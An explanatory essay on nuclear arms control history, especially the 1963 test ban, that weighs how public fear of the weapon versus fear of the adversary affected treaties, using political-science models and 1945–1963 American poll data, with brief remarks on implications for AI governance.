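# Did Public Fear of Nuclear Weapons Help or Hinder Arms Control, and What Does That Suggest for AI?

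## Nuclear testing, fallout and the making of a treaty

Nuclear arms control means agreed limits on the testing, number, type or use of nuclear weapons, short of abolishing them. Governments first discussed such limits within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and they have signed a series of treaties since 1963. Many people feared nuclear war during these decades, and after 1954 many also feared fallout, the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later settles on the ground. Historians and political scientists disagree about whether this fear produced the treaties, shaped their terms or fed the arms race. The question matters for AI because public alarm about the most capable models could push governments toward careful international agreements or toward hasty measures that do little good.

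The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the treaty most directly relevant to the question, but the effect of public fear is hard to isolate because other things changed at the same time. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes several of these changes, drawing on declassified US documents. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and anxiety about fallout grew. In October 1962 the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the two superpowers close to war, which alarmed both the public and the leaders. President John F. Kennedy also had a reason for wanting a ban that had little to do with fallout. He hoped to keep China and other countries from building bombs, and in March 1963 he spoke of a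 possible world of 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Engineers had also learned how to test underground.

These influences also affected one another. Public worry about fallout was one reason the weapons laboratories worked on underground testing, so historians who credit that technology for the treaty are also partly crediting public worry. The treaty then eased that worry. The link between fear and arms control may therefore look strong or weak depending on whether researchers measure fear before or after a treaty is signed.

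### What tests are for, and where the fallout goes

Eight countries have carried out about 2,087 nuclear tests, according to NTI (2023), a US organization that works on nuclear risks. Governments test mainly to learn whether a design works and how large an explosion it produces. NTI also lists other purposes, including measuring an explosion's effects at different distances, finding and correcting safety faults, deterring an adversary, and gaining political standing at home or abroad. A test ban therefore makes new weapons harder to develop, which is why weapons designers and military chiefs have often resisted one.

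An above-ground nuclear explosion mixes radioactive atoms with soil and debris and carries them as high as 50 miles, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Radioactive Fallout From Nuclear Weapons Testing*. Heavy particles fall near the site, but the lightest can circle the world for years before rain or gravity brings them down, so some of the material reaches people far from any test site.

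When a bomb is tested underground, the rock holds in nearly all the radioactive material. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, describes how this happens. Within hundredths of a second the explosion vaporizes the nearby rock and opens a cavity full of hot gas, mostly steam, which pushes the surrounding rock outward. A few tenths of a second later the pressure has fallen to roughly the weight of the rock overhead, and the cavity stops growing. The rock then springs back and locks around the cavity, much as the stones of an arch press against each other. The resulting stress is stronger than the gas pressure inside, so it closes cracks and stops new ones from forming. Most of the steam condenses, other gases seep into pores in the rock, and plugs block the shaft. Depth also helps contain the explosion. By the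 late 1980s US testers buried a device of *Y* kilotons at about 400 × *Y*^(1/3) feet and never at less than 600 feet, which put a 150-kiloton test some 2,100 feet down.

By the same office's figures, atmospheric tests in Nevada between 1951 and 1963 released about 12 billion curies of radioactivity, while US underground tests from 1971 to 1988 released about 54,000. Containment sometimes failed. In 1970 the Baneberry test vented 6.7 million curies, and monitors tracked the material as far as the Canadian border.

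Moving nuclear tests underground prevents most of the fallout while still giving weapons designers most of what they want from a test. Burr and Montford call the 1963 treaty a public health success but conclude that it helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground testing routine. Whether public fear helped arms control therefore depends partly on whether the aim was to reduce fallout or to limit new weapons.

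### A chronology, 1945 to 2026

- 16 July 1945: The United States exploded the first nuclear device, in New Mexico. In August it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- June 1946: The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected.
- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union held its first test, a date given in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017).
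- 31 October 1952: The United States exploded the first hydrogen device, at 10,400 kilotons.
- 28 February 1954 (1 March local time): The US "Bravo" test gave 15,000 kilotons, against an expected 6,000, and its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*.
- May 1955: Five governments began talks on ending tests, at the United Nations.
- November 1958 to September 1961: The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept a moratorium, a temporary halt to testing that no treaty required.
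- October 1962: The Cuban Missile Crisis.
- 5 August 1963: The same three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, as the JFK Library records.
- 1968: The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty committed states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them.
- 1972: The SALT I agreement froze the number of US and Soviet missile launchers, and the ABM Treaty restricted defenses against missiles until the United States left it in 2002.
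- 1974: The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited US and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons.
- 1979: SALT II set ceilings on long-range missiles and bombers, but the Senate never voted on it.
- 1980: China held the last atmospheric test. France had stopped in 1974, and neither country had joined the 1963 treaty, as the United Nations notes.
- 1987: The INF Treaty eliminated US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States withdrew in 2019.
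- 1991: START I cut the two countries' long-range nuclear forces.
- 1992: The United States held its most recent test.
- 24 September 1996: The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a ban on all nuclear tests including underground ones, opened for signature. The Senate rejected it in 1999.
- 2010: New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each.
- September 2017: North Korea held the most recent confirmed test by any state.
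- 5 February 2026: New START expired.
- 19 November 2026: The presidents of the United States, China and Russia announced a dialogue on nuclear risks.

### The four stages of a treaty

Before anyone negotiates a treaty, leaders must decide that a danger deserves their time and that an agreement, rather than more weapons or better shelters, might be the remedy. An account of how public fear affected arms control has to include those decisions, although lawyers usually begin with the negotiations. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study for the Senate, follows treaties from negotiation to termination.

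The parties next negotiate what to limit and how each will check that the others comply, which arms controllers call verification. These depend on each other, because a limit on activity that outsiders can observe from a distance needs little intrusion, while a limit on hidden activity may require inspectors whom a secretive government will not admit. The test ban talks ran into this problem over underground tests.

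The third stage is ratification, a state's final approval of a treaty it has signed. In the United States the president ratifies, but only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. With all 100 present, 67 must agree, so 34 can block. Senators first consider the text, which they may amend, and then vote on a resolution of ratification, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Arthur Rynearson, in an interview on the Senate's role, reasoned that since the Senate may refuse consent for any reason, it may also attach conditions. A minority can therefore block a treaty or demand concessions in return for its votes. The 1963 treaty won 80 votes, 14 more than the 66 required with 99 senators voting. In 1999 the comprehensive ban won 48 votes, short of even a simple majority. Presidents can avoid the two-thirds rule by making other kinds of international agreements. The Congressional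 Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* counts treaties as less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the Second World War era.

The last stage is survival, and a treaty's formal status is a poor guide to it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was still unratified in 1989, fifteen years after it was signed, yet both governments had declared that they would respect its limit. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) counts 188 signatures for the comprehensive ban, and *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, counts 179 ratifications. The ban is still not in force because nine states whose approval it needs have not ratified it. Its monitoring network works anyway, but its short-notice inspections cannot begin. The lack of inspections matters now because Washington alleges that China held a very small test in 2020,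 the Arms Control Association considers the seismic data inconclusive, and President Donald Trump has threatened to resume US testing.

New START had the opposite history, since it was legally binding but had a fixed end date. Russia offered to keep observing its limits and the United States declined, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The expiry left the two countries without an agreed limit on long-range weapons for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. The November 2026 statement has put nuclear risk back on the agenda, but it contains no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*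 (2026).

Whether fear made arms control easier or harder therefore depends on the stage of the process. Public alarm might force a president to address an issue and then, a few years later, give the 34 senators needed to block a treaty a reason to demand inspections that the other side will refuse. A single verdict on whether fear helped would hide both effects.

### Fear, protest and panic

The effect of fear on arms control depends largely on what people fear. People can fear what nuclear explosions do to everyone, whoever sets them off. They can also fear what an adversary will do with its bombs, and may then want their own country to have more. Many people have felt both fears.

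Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds, whatever their position on it. A voter may favor a test ban for ten years and hardly ever think about it. Pollsters measure salience by asking people to name the country's most important problem, and fear by asking how worried they are, and the two measures can diverge. Organized protest is collective action with a demand, such as marches, petitions or lobbying. It takes organizers and money as well as feeling, so a small frightened group may protest when a frightened majority does not.

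People panic when strong fear drives them to act without considering whether the action reduces the danger. A family that reads a civil defense pamphlet with dread and then writes to its senator is afraid but not panicking. Governments panic when fear leads them to skip the review they would normally carry out.

A careful agreement is reciprocal, and its terms fit the danger, can be verified and can last. A panic-driven policy is one that officials adopt quickly under public alarm, with little check on whether it reduces the feared harm. The following signs can help tell them apart.

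| What to look at | Careful agreement | Panic-driven policy |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations | Each party accepts limits in return for the other's | One government acts alone, or the burden falls on whoever is at hand |
| Fit | The terms restrict the activity that causes the harm | The link between measure and harm is weak or unexamined |
| Checking | Each party can detect important violations | Nobody has arranged to find out whether the measure works |
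| Preparation | Technical study and bargaining come before adoption | Adoption follows an alarming event within days or weeks, without study |
| Duration | The terms outlast the alarm and a change of government | The measure lapses, or continues without review, once attention fades |

The speed of a negotiation proves little by itself. The final Moscow talks on the 1963 treaty took 12 days, according to the JFK Library, but they followed more than eight years of negotiation. Real cases will also fit some dangers better than others, as the 1963 treaty fits the danger of fallout more closely than that of an arms race. The two definitions don't cover every case, since a government can also respond to alarm with a sensible measure of its own, or do nothing.

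### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can identify how fear might lead to a treaty and when it might block one, but not what happened in a particular case. Polls give more direct evidence of public opinion. They record what a sample of people answered on a given date, and repeating a question can reveal a trend, but wording affects the answers, and a poll can't establish that a president acted on it. Radiation measurements establish only how much fallout people received and whether their worry was in proportion to it. Studies of civil defense, the government programs to help civilians survive an attack, show how officials tried to manage fear, but people who volunteer for a shelter study or keep a pamphlet may differ from those who do not.

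Government records are the best evidence of motive because they contain the arguments officials made to each other in private. But officials write with readers in mind, and they may leave out pressures too familiar to need mentioning. The 65 documents that Burr and Montford published are all American, so they provide only secondhand evidence of Soviet motives.

Comparing periods tests whether agreements tend to follow high fear, but there are few treaties to compare, and leaders, technology and relations between the powers changed along with the public mood. Experiments avoid the second problem by showing a frightening text to a randomly chosen half of the participants, so researchers can attribute a later difference in opinion to the text. But they measure questionnaire answers given minutes afterward, which are very different from the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs.

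## How public fear could help or hinder an agreement

A president who wants a treaty needs one text that satisfies both a foreign government and the legislature at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes this as a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators bargain to reach a tentative agreement. At the second, each side's constituents decide whether to ratify it. Putnam counts as ratification any decision at home that the agreement needs to take effect, so the second level can include ministries, armed services and public opinion as well as a Senate vote, and it can exist in dictatorships too.

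Putnam uses the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that would pass at home. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so a larger win-set on either side makes agreement more likely. Constituents choose between the proposed treaty and no treaty, so those who expect to lose little without an agreement will accept fewer treaties.

Putnam's argument implies that fear of the weapon and fear of the adversary should have opposite effects, though Putnam does not draw this distinction. Fear of the weapon makes the absence of a treaty seem more dangerous, which should widen the win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home. Fear of the adversary should narrow it, because legislators who see more danger in a broken treaty will demand more verification than the other government may allow.

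### A worked example

Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union are discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, and the only open question is how many on-site inspections to allow each year. In this example, with invented numbers, the chance that cheating goes undetected is 100% with no inspections and falls by 5 percentage points with each annual inspection, so with 20 inspections no cheating would go undetected.

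A senator weighs two harms. *W* is the harm from continued testing that the ban would prevent, and *A* is the harm if the Soviet Union cheats undetected. With *n* inspections, the senator votes for the treaty if

*W* ≥ *A* × (1 − *n*/20), which means *n* ≥ 20 × (1 − *W*/*A*).

The treaty needs 67 votes, so if senators are ranked from the fewest inspections demanded to the most, it must satisfy the 67th. Soviet leaders worry about spying and will accept at most six inspections.

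| Public mood | *W* | *A* | Fewest inspections the 67th senator accepts | Possible treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60 | 100 | 8 | None |
| More fear of the weapon | 75 | 100 | 5 | 5 or 6 inspections |
| More fear of the adversary | 60 | 150 | 12 | None |
| Both fears up by half | 90 | 150 | 8 | None |

The senator demands eight inspections in both the first and last rows, even though people are much more afraid in the last, because only the ratio of *W* to *A* matters. A poll showing that people worry more about nuclear war in general is therefore not enough to determine whether a treaty has become easier to ratify.

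Fear of the weapon can also lead to a treaty with fewer inspections. When senators will settle for five inspections, Soviet negotiators who know this can refuse to allow a sixth. Putnam argues more generally that a wide win-set helps a leader reach a deal but weakens the leader's bargaining position. If *W* rose to equal *A*, the senator would accept a treaty with no inspections at all, so enough fear of the weapon could produce an agreement that nobody can check.

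Negotiators can also ban only the tests that outsiders can detect from a distance, as they did in 1963. Fear of the adversary then has less effect on the vote.

The example leaves out fear in Moscow, which could move the Soviet limit up or down. It also leaves out the possibility that fear of the adversary could raise *W* as well as *A*, since a ban would stop the adversary's tests too. And it assumes that senators share the public's fears or respond to them.

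### What publicity does to a negotiation

People in a country who debate an arms treaty mostly want the same things from it. As Putnam observes, hardly anyone complains that a treaty cuts the opponent's arsenal too deeply. They disagree about how much risk of deadlock to accept in order to get more. The objections therefore come mainly from hawks, who favor confrontation or military strength over compromise, and they make it more likely that a leader will sign a treaty that the legislature then rejects.

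Publicity can make an agreement harder to reach. Putnam argues that when an issue becomes politicized, it often draws in groups that worry less about having no agreement, as seems to have happened with the Panama Canal treaties of the 1970s. Public attention might therefore narrow the range of deals that could win domestic approval (the "win-set"), even when most people favor a deal. But a frightened public might be a group that does worry about having no agreement, so the effect of publicity depends on which groups become active.

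Popular support is also not enough if the leader objects. By Putnam's account, perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate in 1919 would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, as would Britain and France. President Woodrow Wilson refused the reservations, and the treaty failed.

### The ratification premium

Senators must also decide how far to trust the president's judgment that a treaty is safe. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, built a formal model of this problem. Each politician in it values two things, consumption at home and advantage over the adversary:

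*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*)

Here *m* is the share of national resources spent on the military, *f* is the adversary's share, and *g* measures how much the politician values the advantage. Hawks have a high *g* and doves a low one. A politician with a low enough *g* would want to cut military spending even if the adversary did not.

That preference creates the dove's problem. The president knows whether the adversary will keep its side of the bargain, but the senator whose vote completes the two-thirds majority does not. If a hawk signs, the senator can infer that the treaty is safe, since a hawk would not want the cuts otherwise. A dove might sign either way. Kreps and colleagues leave ordinary voters out of the model, partly because voters seldom follow the details. In a Pew survey in December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, 83 percent of Americans had heard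 little or nothing about it.

A senator who specializes in defense and knows as much as the president about the adversary can help a dovish president win approval for arms cuts. Such senators tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, so their endorsement carries weight. Without an endorsement, the president can propose modest cuts that a specialist would accept, or deeper cuts that the Senate will sometimes reject. The Senate can't approve the deeper cuts every time, because a dovish president would then propose them even when the adversary was going to cheat.

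The president can also buy the endorsement, usually with more military spending in areas that the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call this the ratification premium. In the model, a bought endorsement still convinces the deciding senator, because the specialist would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty than a safe one, and everyone can see the price.

The two SALT agreements illustrate the difference. Richard Nixon, a hawk, promised the military a new submarine and a new bomber in 1972, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said these were things the administration was "determined to do anyway." The Senate approved both parts of the package, the ABM Treaty and SALT I, by 88 votes to 2. Jimmy Carter had cancelled the same bomber and had spoken of eliminating all nuclear weapons. When he sought support for SALT II in 1979, he had proposed a 3 percent real increase in military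 spending. Senator Sam Nunn, a defense specialist from Carter's own party, asked for at least 4 to 5 percent. In December Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and the administration withdrew the treaty.

This comparison supports the idea that dovish presidents have to concede more to get treaties approved, but it can't separate the effect of a president's reputation from that of events. Nixon sought approval during a thaw with Moscow and Carter during a run of crises, and a hawk might also have struggled in 1979. Nunn is also an imperfect fit, because he was slightly more dovish than the deciding senator on the ideology measure that Kreps and colleagues use. Still, their second pair of treaties shows the same pattern. The Senate approved George W. Bush's 2002 arms treaty unanimously, while Barack Obama won approval of New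 START by agreeing to a major modernization of the nuclear arsenal.

In this model, fear of the adversary raises the premium, and past some point no premium is large enough. Fear of the weapon might push a president to negotiate, but it doesn't reassure a senator who doubts the other side will comply. It could even deepen that doubt if senators suspect the president is signing to calm the public. Fear could also lead to both a treaty and an arms buildup, so counting treaties will overstate how much public alarm restrained the arms race.

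### When one leader faces no voters

A democratic leader has to persuade voters, who know less about the adversary and can vote the leader out. An autocrat usually doesn't have to. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that this difference affects whether hawks or doves are better placed to make peace with a rival. Hawks have credibility at home because voters assume that a hawk would compromise only for good reason. Doves are motivated to compromise, but voters doubt them for that reason. Credibility matters more when leaders face elections, which gives hawks the advantage. Doves who don't face elections can act on their preference for compromise.

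Some autocrats do answer to powerful colleagues. Goldfien replies that these colleagues tend to be well informed about foreign affairs, so they learn little from a leader's hawkish reputation. Foreign governments should therefore prefer to deal with an elected hawk who can deliver an agreement or an unelected dove who wants one, and the most promising pair is one of each.

Goldfien tests the argument on Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and on Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Both pairs match the combination the argument favors, and both made peace. The cases can show how the combination worked, but not how much it improved the odds, because they include no failures or other pairings. The argument also concerns improved relations between rivals in general, and an arms treaty is only one part of that.

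If Goldfien is right, public fear could influence policy more easily in Washington than in Moscow. Frightened Americans could vote against a president, while frightened Soviet citizens could only hope that their leaders shared their fear. NIPP (2025), a US defense policy institute, sees this as a basic problem with disarmament activism because activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. Under Putnam's theory, this imbalance might do harm because the other government can hold out for better terms if voters want a deal more than their leader does and can remove the leader for refusing one.

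### How protest reaches policy

Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who had joined the nuclear freeze campaign as a student, gives the public a more active role than Putnam does. In *Beyond two-level games* (Knopf, 1993), a study of the missile talks of the 1980s, he argues that people outside government can shape a negotiation's agenda as well as limit what a leader can sign. He also adds allied governments as a third level, because protest in one country can affect another through an alliance.

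In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), Knopf summarized his research on protest, most of it from the 1990s. He had concluded that protest has the most effect before negotiations start, when it can force a government to take up arms control or to put one proposal ahead of others. President Dwight Eisenhower, for example, was open to arms control but preferred other ideas to a test ban until American and foreign protest led his administration to give the ban priority. Once serious bargaining began, protesters had little influence on the details. They could matter again at ratification by helping a sympathetic president win votes in the Senate.

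The agenda of arms talks is sometimes hard to separate from the details of a treaty. Deciding to negotiate about testing instead of missile numbers already settles much of what a treaty can do. Protest about fallout might therefore have shaped the terms of a test ban even if no protester influenced the talks themselves.

Knopf describes several ways in which activists can affect policy:

- They can mobilize public opinion and put political pressure on leaders.
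- They can form alliances with members of Congress, or strengthen officials who already agree with them.
- They can supply information and proposals that officials find persuasive.
- They can make certain weapons or practices seem morally unacceptable.
- They can lead officials to learn more about nuclear danger, if only because officials must prepare for talks.

Knopf acknowledges that the last of these is speculative. He also points out that people can draw different conclusions from the same facts about a weapon's effects. Some decide that governments must abolish nuclear weapons, others that governments should make deterrence more stable, and others that their own side needs superiority, so fear of nuclear war does not by itself lead people to favor a treaty.

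The agenda effect has statistical support. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998), a statistical analysis with several variables, found that protest was a significant source of US decisions to seek talks on long-range nuclear weapons. This evidence concerns organized protest, though, and a frightened public that never organizes might have no such effect.

### Why rivals fail to act on a shared danger

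The theories so far are mostly about what would get an agreement through once a negotiation is under way. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, asked why great powers so often fail to act together against dangers that threaten everyone. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces a summary of his dissertation, which covers attempts at international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

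Sears drew on the idea of securitization, which means presenting something as a threat so grave that it justifies extraordinary measures. Leaders can present a dangerous technology either as a threat to humanity, which calls for joint control, or as a threat from a rival state, which calls for staying ahead. Joint action fails when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the shared danger. Sears argued that three conditions influence which account prevails: how stable the balance of power is, what leaders believe about the threat, and the power and interests of the domestic groups that define threats for the public.

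This is close to the distinction in the worked example, but Sears applied it to whole governments. The distinction also implies that a terrifying weapon may make agreement harder, because the more powerful a weapon is, the worse it would be for a rival to have it alone. But Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find the existing explanations for such failures ad hoc and unconvincing. Limited agreements between enemies are fairly common. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states.

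### When leaders create the fear

All these arguments are harder to test because leaders often help to create public fear instead of just responding to it. Putnam notes that a negotiator can show resolve by rallying people at home, for instance by talking about a "missile gap," the claim in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Such talk may permanently change attitudes and make a later compromise harder to ratify. A leader might also stress the horror of nuclear war to win support for a treaty already under negotiation.

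If leaders often shape public opinion, a match between public fear and government policy proves little, because the policy may have caused the fear. Knopf used his statistical results to argue against scholars who treat the public as purely reactive, but protest could have an independent effect even if leaders shaped much of the wider public's mood. Researchers can get better evidence from timing, by checking whether worry rose after a nuclear test or an accident, or only after officials began to warn about it. They can also check whether officials were privately trying to calm the public or alarm it.

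### What the theories predict

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Fear of the weapon makes people accept weaker verification, and fear of the adversary makes them demand more (based on Putnam). | General worry predicts support for treaties equally well, whatever people are afraid of. |
| Dovish presidents pay more than hawks to win ratification, and the price rises when the adversary seems less trustworthy (Kreps and colleagues). | Doves win ratification as cheaply as hawks when relations with the adversary are similar. |
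| Rivals make peace most readily when an elected hawk faces an unelected dove, and fear among an autocrat's citizens has little effect (Goldfien). | Other pairings succeed as often, or records show autocrats giving way to a frightened public. |
| Protest comes before decisions to open talks and leaves few marks on the detailed terms (Knopf). | Talks open as often without protest, or negotiators change detailed terms to satisfy protesters. |
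| Great powers accept joint control when rivalry eases, and a greater danger alone is not enough (Sears). | Rivals accept strict joint limits while their hostility is at its height. |
| Where leaders create fear, public worry follows official warnings (the objection above). | Worry rises first, and officials try to reduce it. |

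## What polls recorded from 1945 to 1963

Polls can test several of these predictions. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), an MIT dissertation, compares more than 500 surveys with government decisions on four arms control proposals. The chapter on the test ban uses 42 national polls, 18 state polls and one poll of elites. Many of the national polls came from Gallup or the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), which also ran more than 90 confidential surveys for the State Department between 1945 and 1958. The national and state samples were American, so they don't measure fear in the Soviet Union.

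### From Hiroshima to the hydrogen bomb

Few Americans regretted the atomic bombing of Japan just after it happened. In October 1945, 5 percent thought the United States should have used no atomic bombs, while 23 percent wished it had quickly dropped many more before Japan could surrender. When pollsters asked a similar question in September 1948, 12 percent would have used none and 15 percent would have used more.

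Trust in the Soviet Union fell much faster. In August 1945, 56 percent of Americans expected it to cooperate with the United States after the war, but by October only 38 percent did. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet nuclear test, 19 percent thought the United States could count on Russia to meet it halfway. Many Americans therefore distrusted the Soviet Union years before most had heard of fallout.

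Many people wanted an agreement anyway. Early in 1950 Gallup asked whether the United States should try again to reach a deal with Russia on the atom bomb before trying to build a hydrogen bomb, and 49 percent said yes. After President Harry Truman announced that the country would build the hydrogen bomb, Gallup asked about seeking a deal covering both weapons, and 69 percent said yes. Among college graduates, the figure rose from 50 to 79 percent.

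Graham calls this a dramatic change of attitude, but the two questions were worded differently. Someone who wanted to negotiate and build the new bomb at the same time could reasonably have said no to the first and yes to the second, so the new wording probably explains some of the 20-point rise. The announcement may well have had an effect too, since the wording alone doesn't easily explain why graduates moved by 29 points and the public as a whole by 20, unless graduates had read the condition more closely.

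### Stopping tests and agreeing to stop

Polls on nuclear testing show the same distinction between giving something up alone and giving it up together. Graham's main finding is that Americans treated the test ban as two separate issues, opposing a halt to American tests alone but supporting an agreement under which the Soviet Union would also stop.

A NORC survey in March 1955 shows how this worked. NORC asked whether the United States should continue its hydrogen bomb tests or stop them now. Eighty percent said continue and 15 percent said stop. NORC then asked the 80 percent whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia and the United States, to sign an agreement to stop. Sixty-two percent of them said yes, or about 50 percent of the whole sample (0.62 × 80). Graham adds the 15 percent who had already said stop, for a total of about 65 percent in favor of a ban. Another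 27 percent wanted to keep testing regardless, and 8 percent had no opinion.

Graham assumes that the 15 percent would have accepted an agreement, though NORC never asked them about one. The assumption seems safe, since they were willing to stop testing with nothing in return. From the 1955 survey, a reporter could accurately have written either that four-fifths of Americans backed testing or that two-thirds wanted to ban it. NORC repeated both questions early in 1956, and 83 percent wanted to continue testing.

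From 1946 to 1963, an average of 60 percent supported continued testing and 28 percent opposed it. Support for an agreement with the Soviet Union averaged 67 percent.

These figures bear on two questions that the theories left open. The first is whether leaders create the opinions they later appear to follow. Most of the public favored an agreement in 1955, two years before President Eisenhower came to support one and a year before the Democratic candidate Adlai Stevenson made testing a campaign issue. College graduates, whom Graham uses as a stand-in for people who follow foreign affairs closely, opposed an agreement in 1955 and 1956, but supported it more strongly than other people did once Eisenhower had changed his position. So college graduates seem to have followed the government, while the wider public did not need persuading.

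The polls are much less helpful on how much verification people would have demanded. In April 1957, 87 percent of respondents to a Minnesota poll thought the United States could not count on Russia to halt its tests if America halted its own. NORC's question about an agreement did not mention inspections or cheating, so people who said yes were approving of a ban that everyone would keep. Their answers can't show how many inspections they would have insisted on, or whether they would have wanted a ban that nobody could check.

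### How much fallout mattered

In April 1954, weeks after fallout from the Bravo test had reached the *Lucky Dragon*, Gallup asked whether the United States should call off the rest of its planned hydrogen bomb tests. Seventy-one percent wanted the tests to continue.

Over the next few years, many more people learned what fallout was. In March 1955 only 17 percent could correctly define the word, and by November 1961, 56 percent could, the largest gain in knowledge Graham found on any nuclear or arms control subject. Worry grew as well. In April 1957, 52 percent thought fallout from current tests was a real danger. But in May 1958, 62 percent of Minnesotans still wanted the government to carry out its scheduled tests in the Pacific, and 27 percent wanted to cancel them, including a few who would cancel them only if Russia could be trusted to stop.

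These answers are consistent partly because people tended to place the harm in the future. In 1958, more people than not expected fallout from continued testing to threaten the health of later generations, but in November 1961, 61 percent thought the air did not contain enough fallout to endanger anyone at the time. Many people also accepted arguments for more tests. In July 1957, the argument that new bombs would produce less fallout persuaded 49 percent, and the argument that testing would help develop nuclear power for peaceful uses persuaded 60 percent.

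Graham concludes that fallout played a limited part in public opinion, mainly because only about 10 to 20 percent of people gave it as their reason for stopping tests or supporting a ban. That is a share of everyone polled, including the majority who did not want to stop testing and so had no reason to give. In the Minnesota poll of May 1958, 44 percent of those who wanted to cancel the tests cited the danger from fallout, far more than cited anything else, but those citing fallout were about 12 percent of the whole sample. An Iowa poll in November 1961 gave nearly the same result, with 32 percent opposing new atmospheric tests and 36 percent of those opponents citing fallout. Fallout was thus the leading reason for opposing tests, but it did not persuade most people to oppose them.

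Fear of fallout seems to have had even less to do with support for an agreement. In Gallup's April 1957 survey, 29 percent of people both favored a ban that included Russia and thought fallout was dangerous. Graham puts support for a ban at that time between 60 and 69 percent. If the two opinions had been unrelated, between 31 and 36 percent of people would have held both (0.52, the share who thought fallout was dangerous, multiplied by 0.60 and by 0.69). So, if all the percentages refer to the full sample, people who feared fallout were no more likely than others to want a ban.

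Pollsters did not ask about a test ban until 1955, after the Bravo accident, so nobody can compare support before and after it. In 1950, 69 percent wanted a deal on atomic and hydrogen bombs, which suggests that most Americans liked the idea of an agreement well before Bravo, although that question did not mention testing.

### Was opinion volatile?

The political scientist Eugene Rosi, in work published from 1965 onward, noticed that people answered questions about testing differently from questions about an agreement, but he still described opinion as volatile. Graham replies that Rosi looked mainly at the years 1954 to 1958, and that opinion looks unstable only when researchers plot answers to both kinds of question on one graph. Across the period, answers depended heavily on what pollsters asked and when.

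| Date | Poll | What people were asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Gallup | Call off the remaining H-bomb tests, or go ahead? | 71% go ahead |
| March 1955 | NORC | Continue H-bomb tests, or stop now? | 80% continue, 15% stop |
| May 1958 | Minnesota | Make the scheduled tests, or cancel them? | 62% make them, 27% cancel |
| November 1959 | Gallup | Continue the US-Soviet agreement to stop testing for another year? | 77% yes |
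| March 1960 | Minnesota | Is it a good idea to start testing again this year? | 28% good idea, 51% poor idea |
| September 1961 | Minnesota | Approve of the US testing again after Russia did? | 89% approve |
| November 1961 | Iowa | Resume testing in the atmosphere? | 55% yes, 32% no |
| October 1963 | Iowa | Favor the United States signing the test ban treaty? | 69% favor, 13% oppose |

Although the 77 percent usually given for Gallup's November 1959 question looks like a reversal of earlier results, the question's wording reconciles it with Graham's main finding. Gallup told people that the United States and Russia had "made an agreement" to stop testing until the end of the year. No treaty required this moratorium, but calling it an agreement made it similar to the proposals Americans had supported since 1955.

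The paper does not reconcile this with another of his claims, that the moratorium had little public support and that Eisenhower and Kennedy weakened themselves by keeping to it. If three-quarters of Americans wanted the moratorium extended, the presidents were doing what the public wanted, at least in 1959. The Minnesota poll of March 1960 also suggests public support, and its question did not mention any agreement.

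Graham treats that Minnesota poll as an exception and excludes it when calculating how stable support for testing was. He also excludes two questions about atmospheric tests that pollsters asked when the United States was already testing underground. Excluding all three raises average support from 60 to 63 percent and lowers the standard deviation, a measure of how far polls typically fell from the average, from 14.5 to 12.6 points. He has a good argument for removing the two atmospheric questions, since a person could oppose atmospheric tests and still support testing. Removing the Minnesota poll, which was taken during the moratorium, is harder to defend because it is the best evidence that opinion could turn against testing. Even without the three results, polls within one standard deviation of the average range from a bare majority to just over three-quarters in favor of testing.

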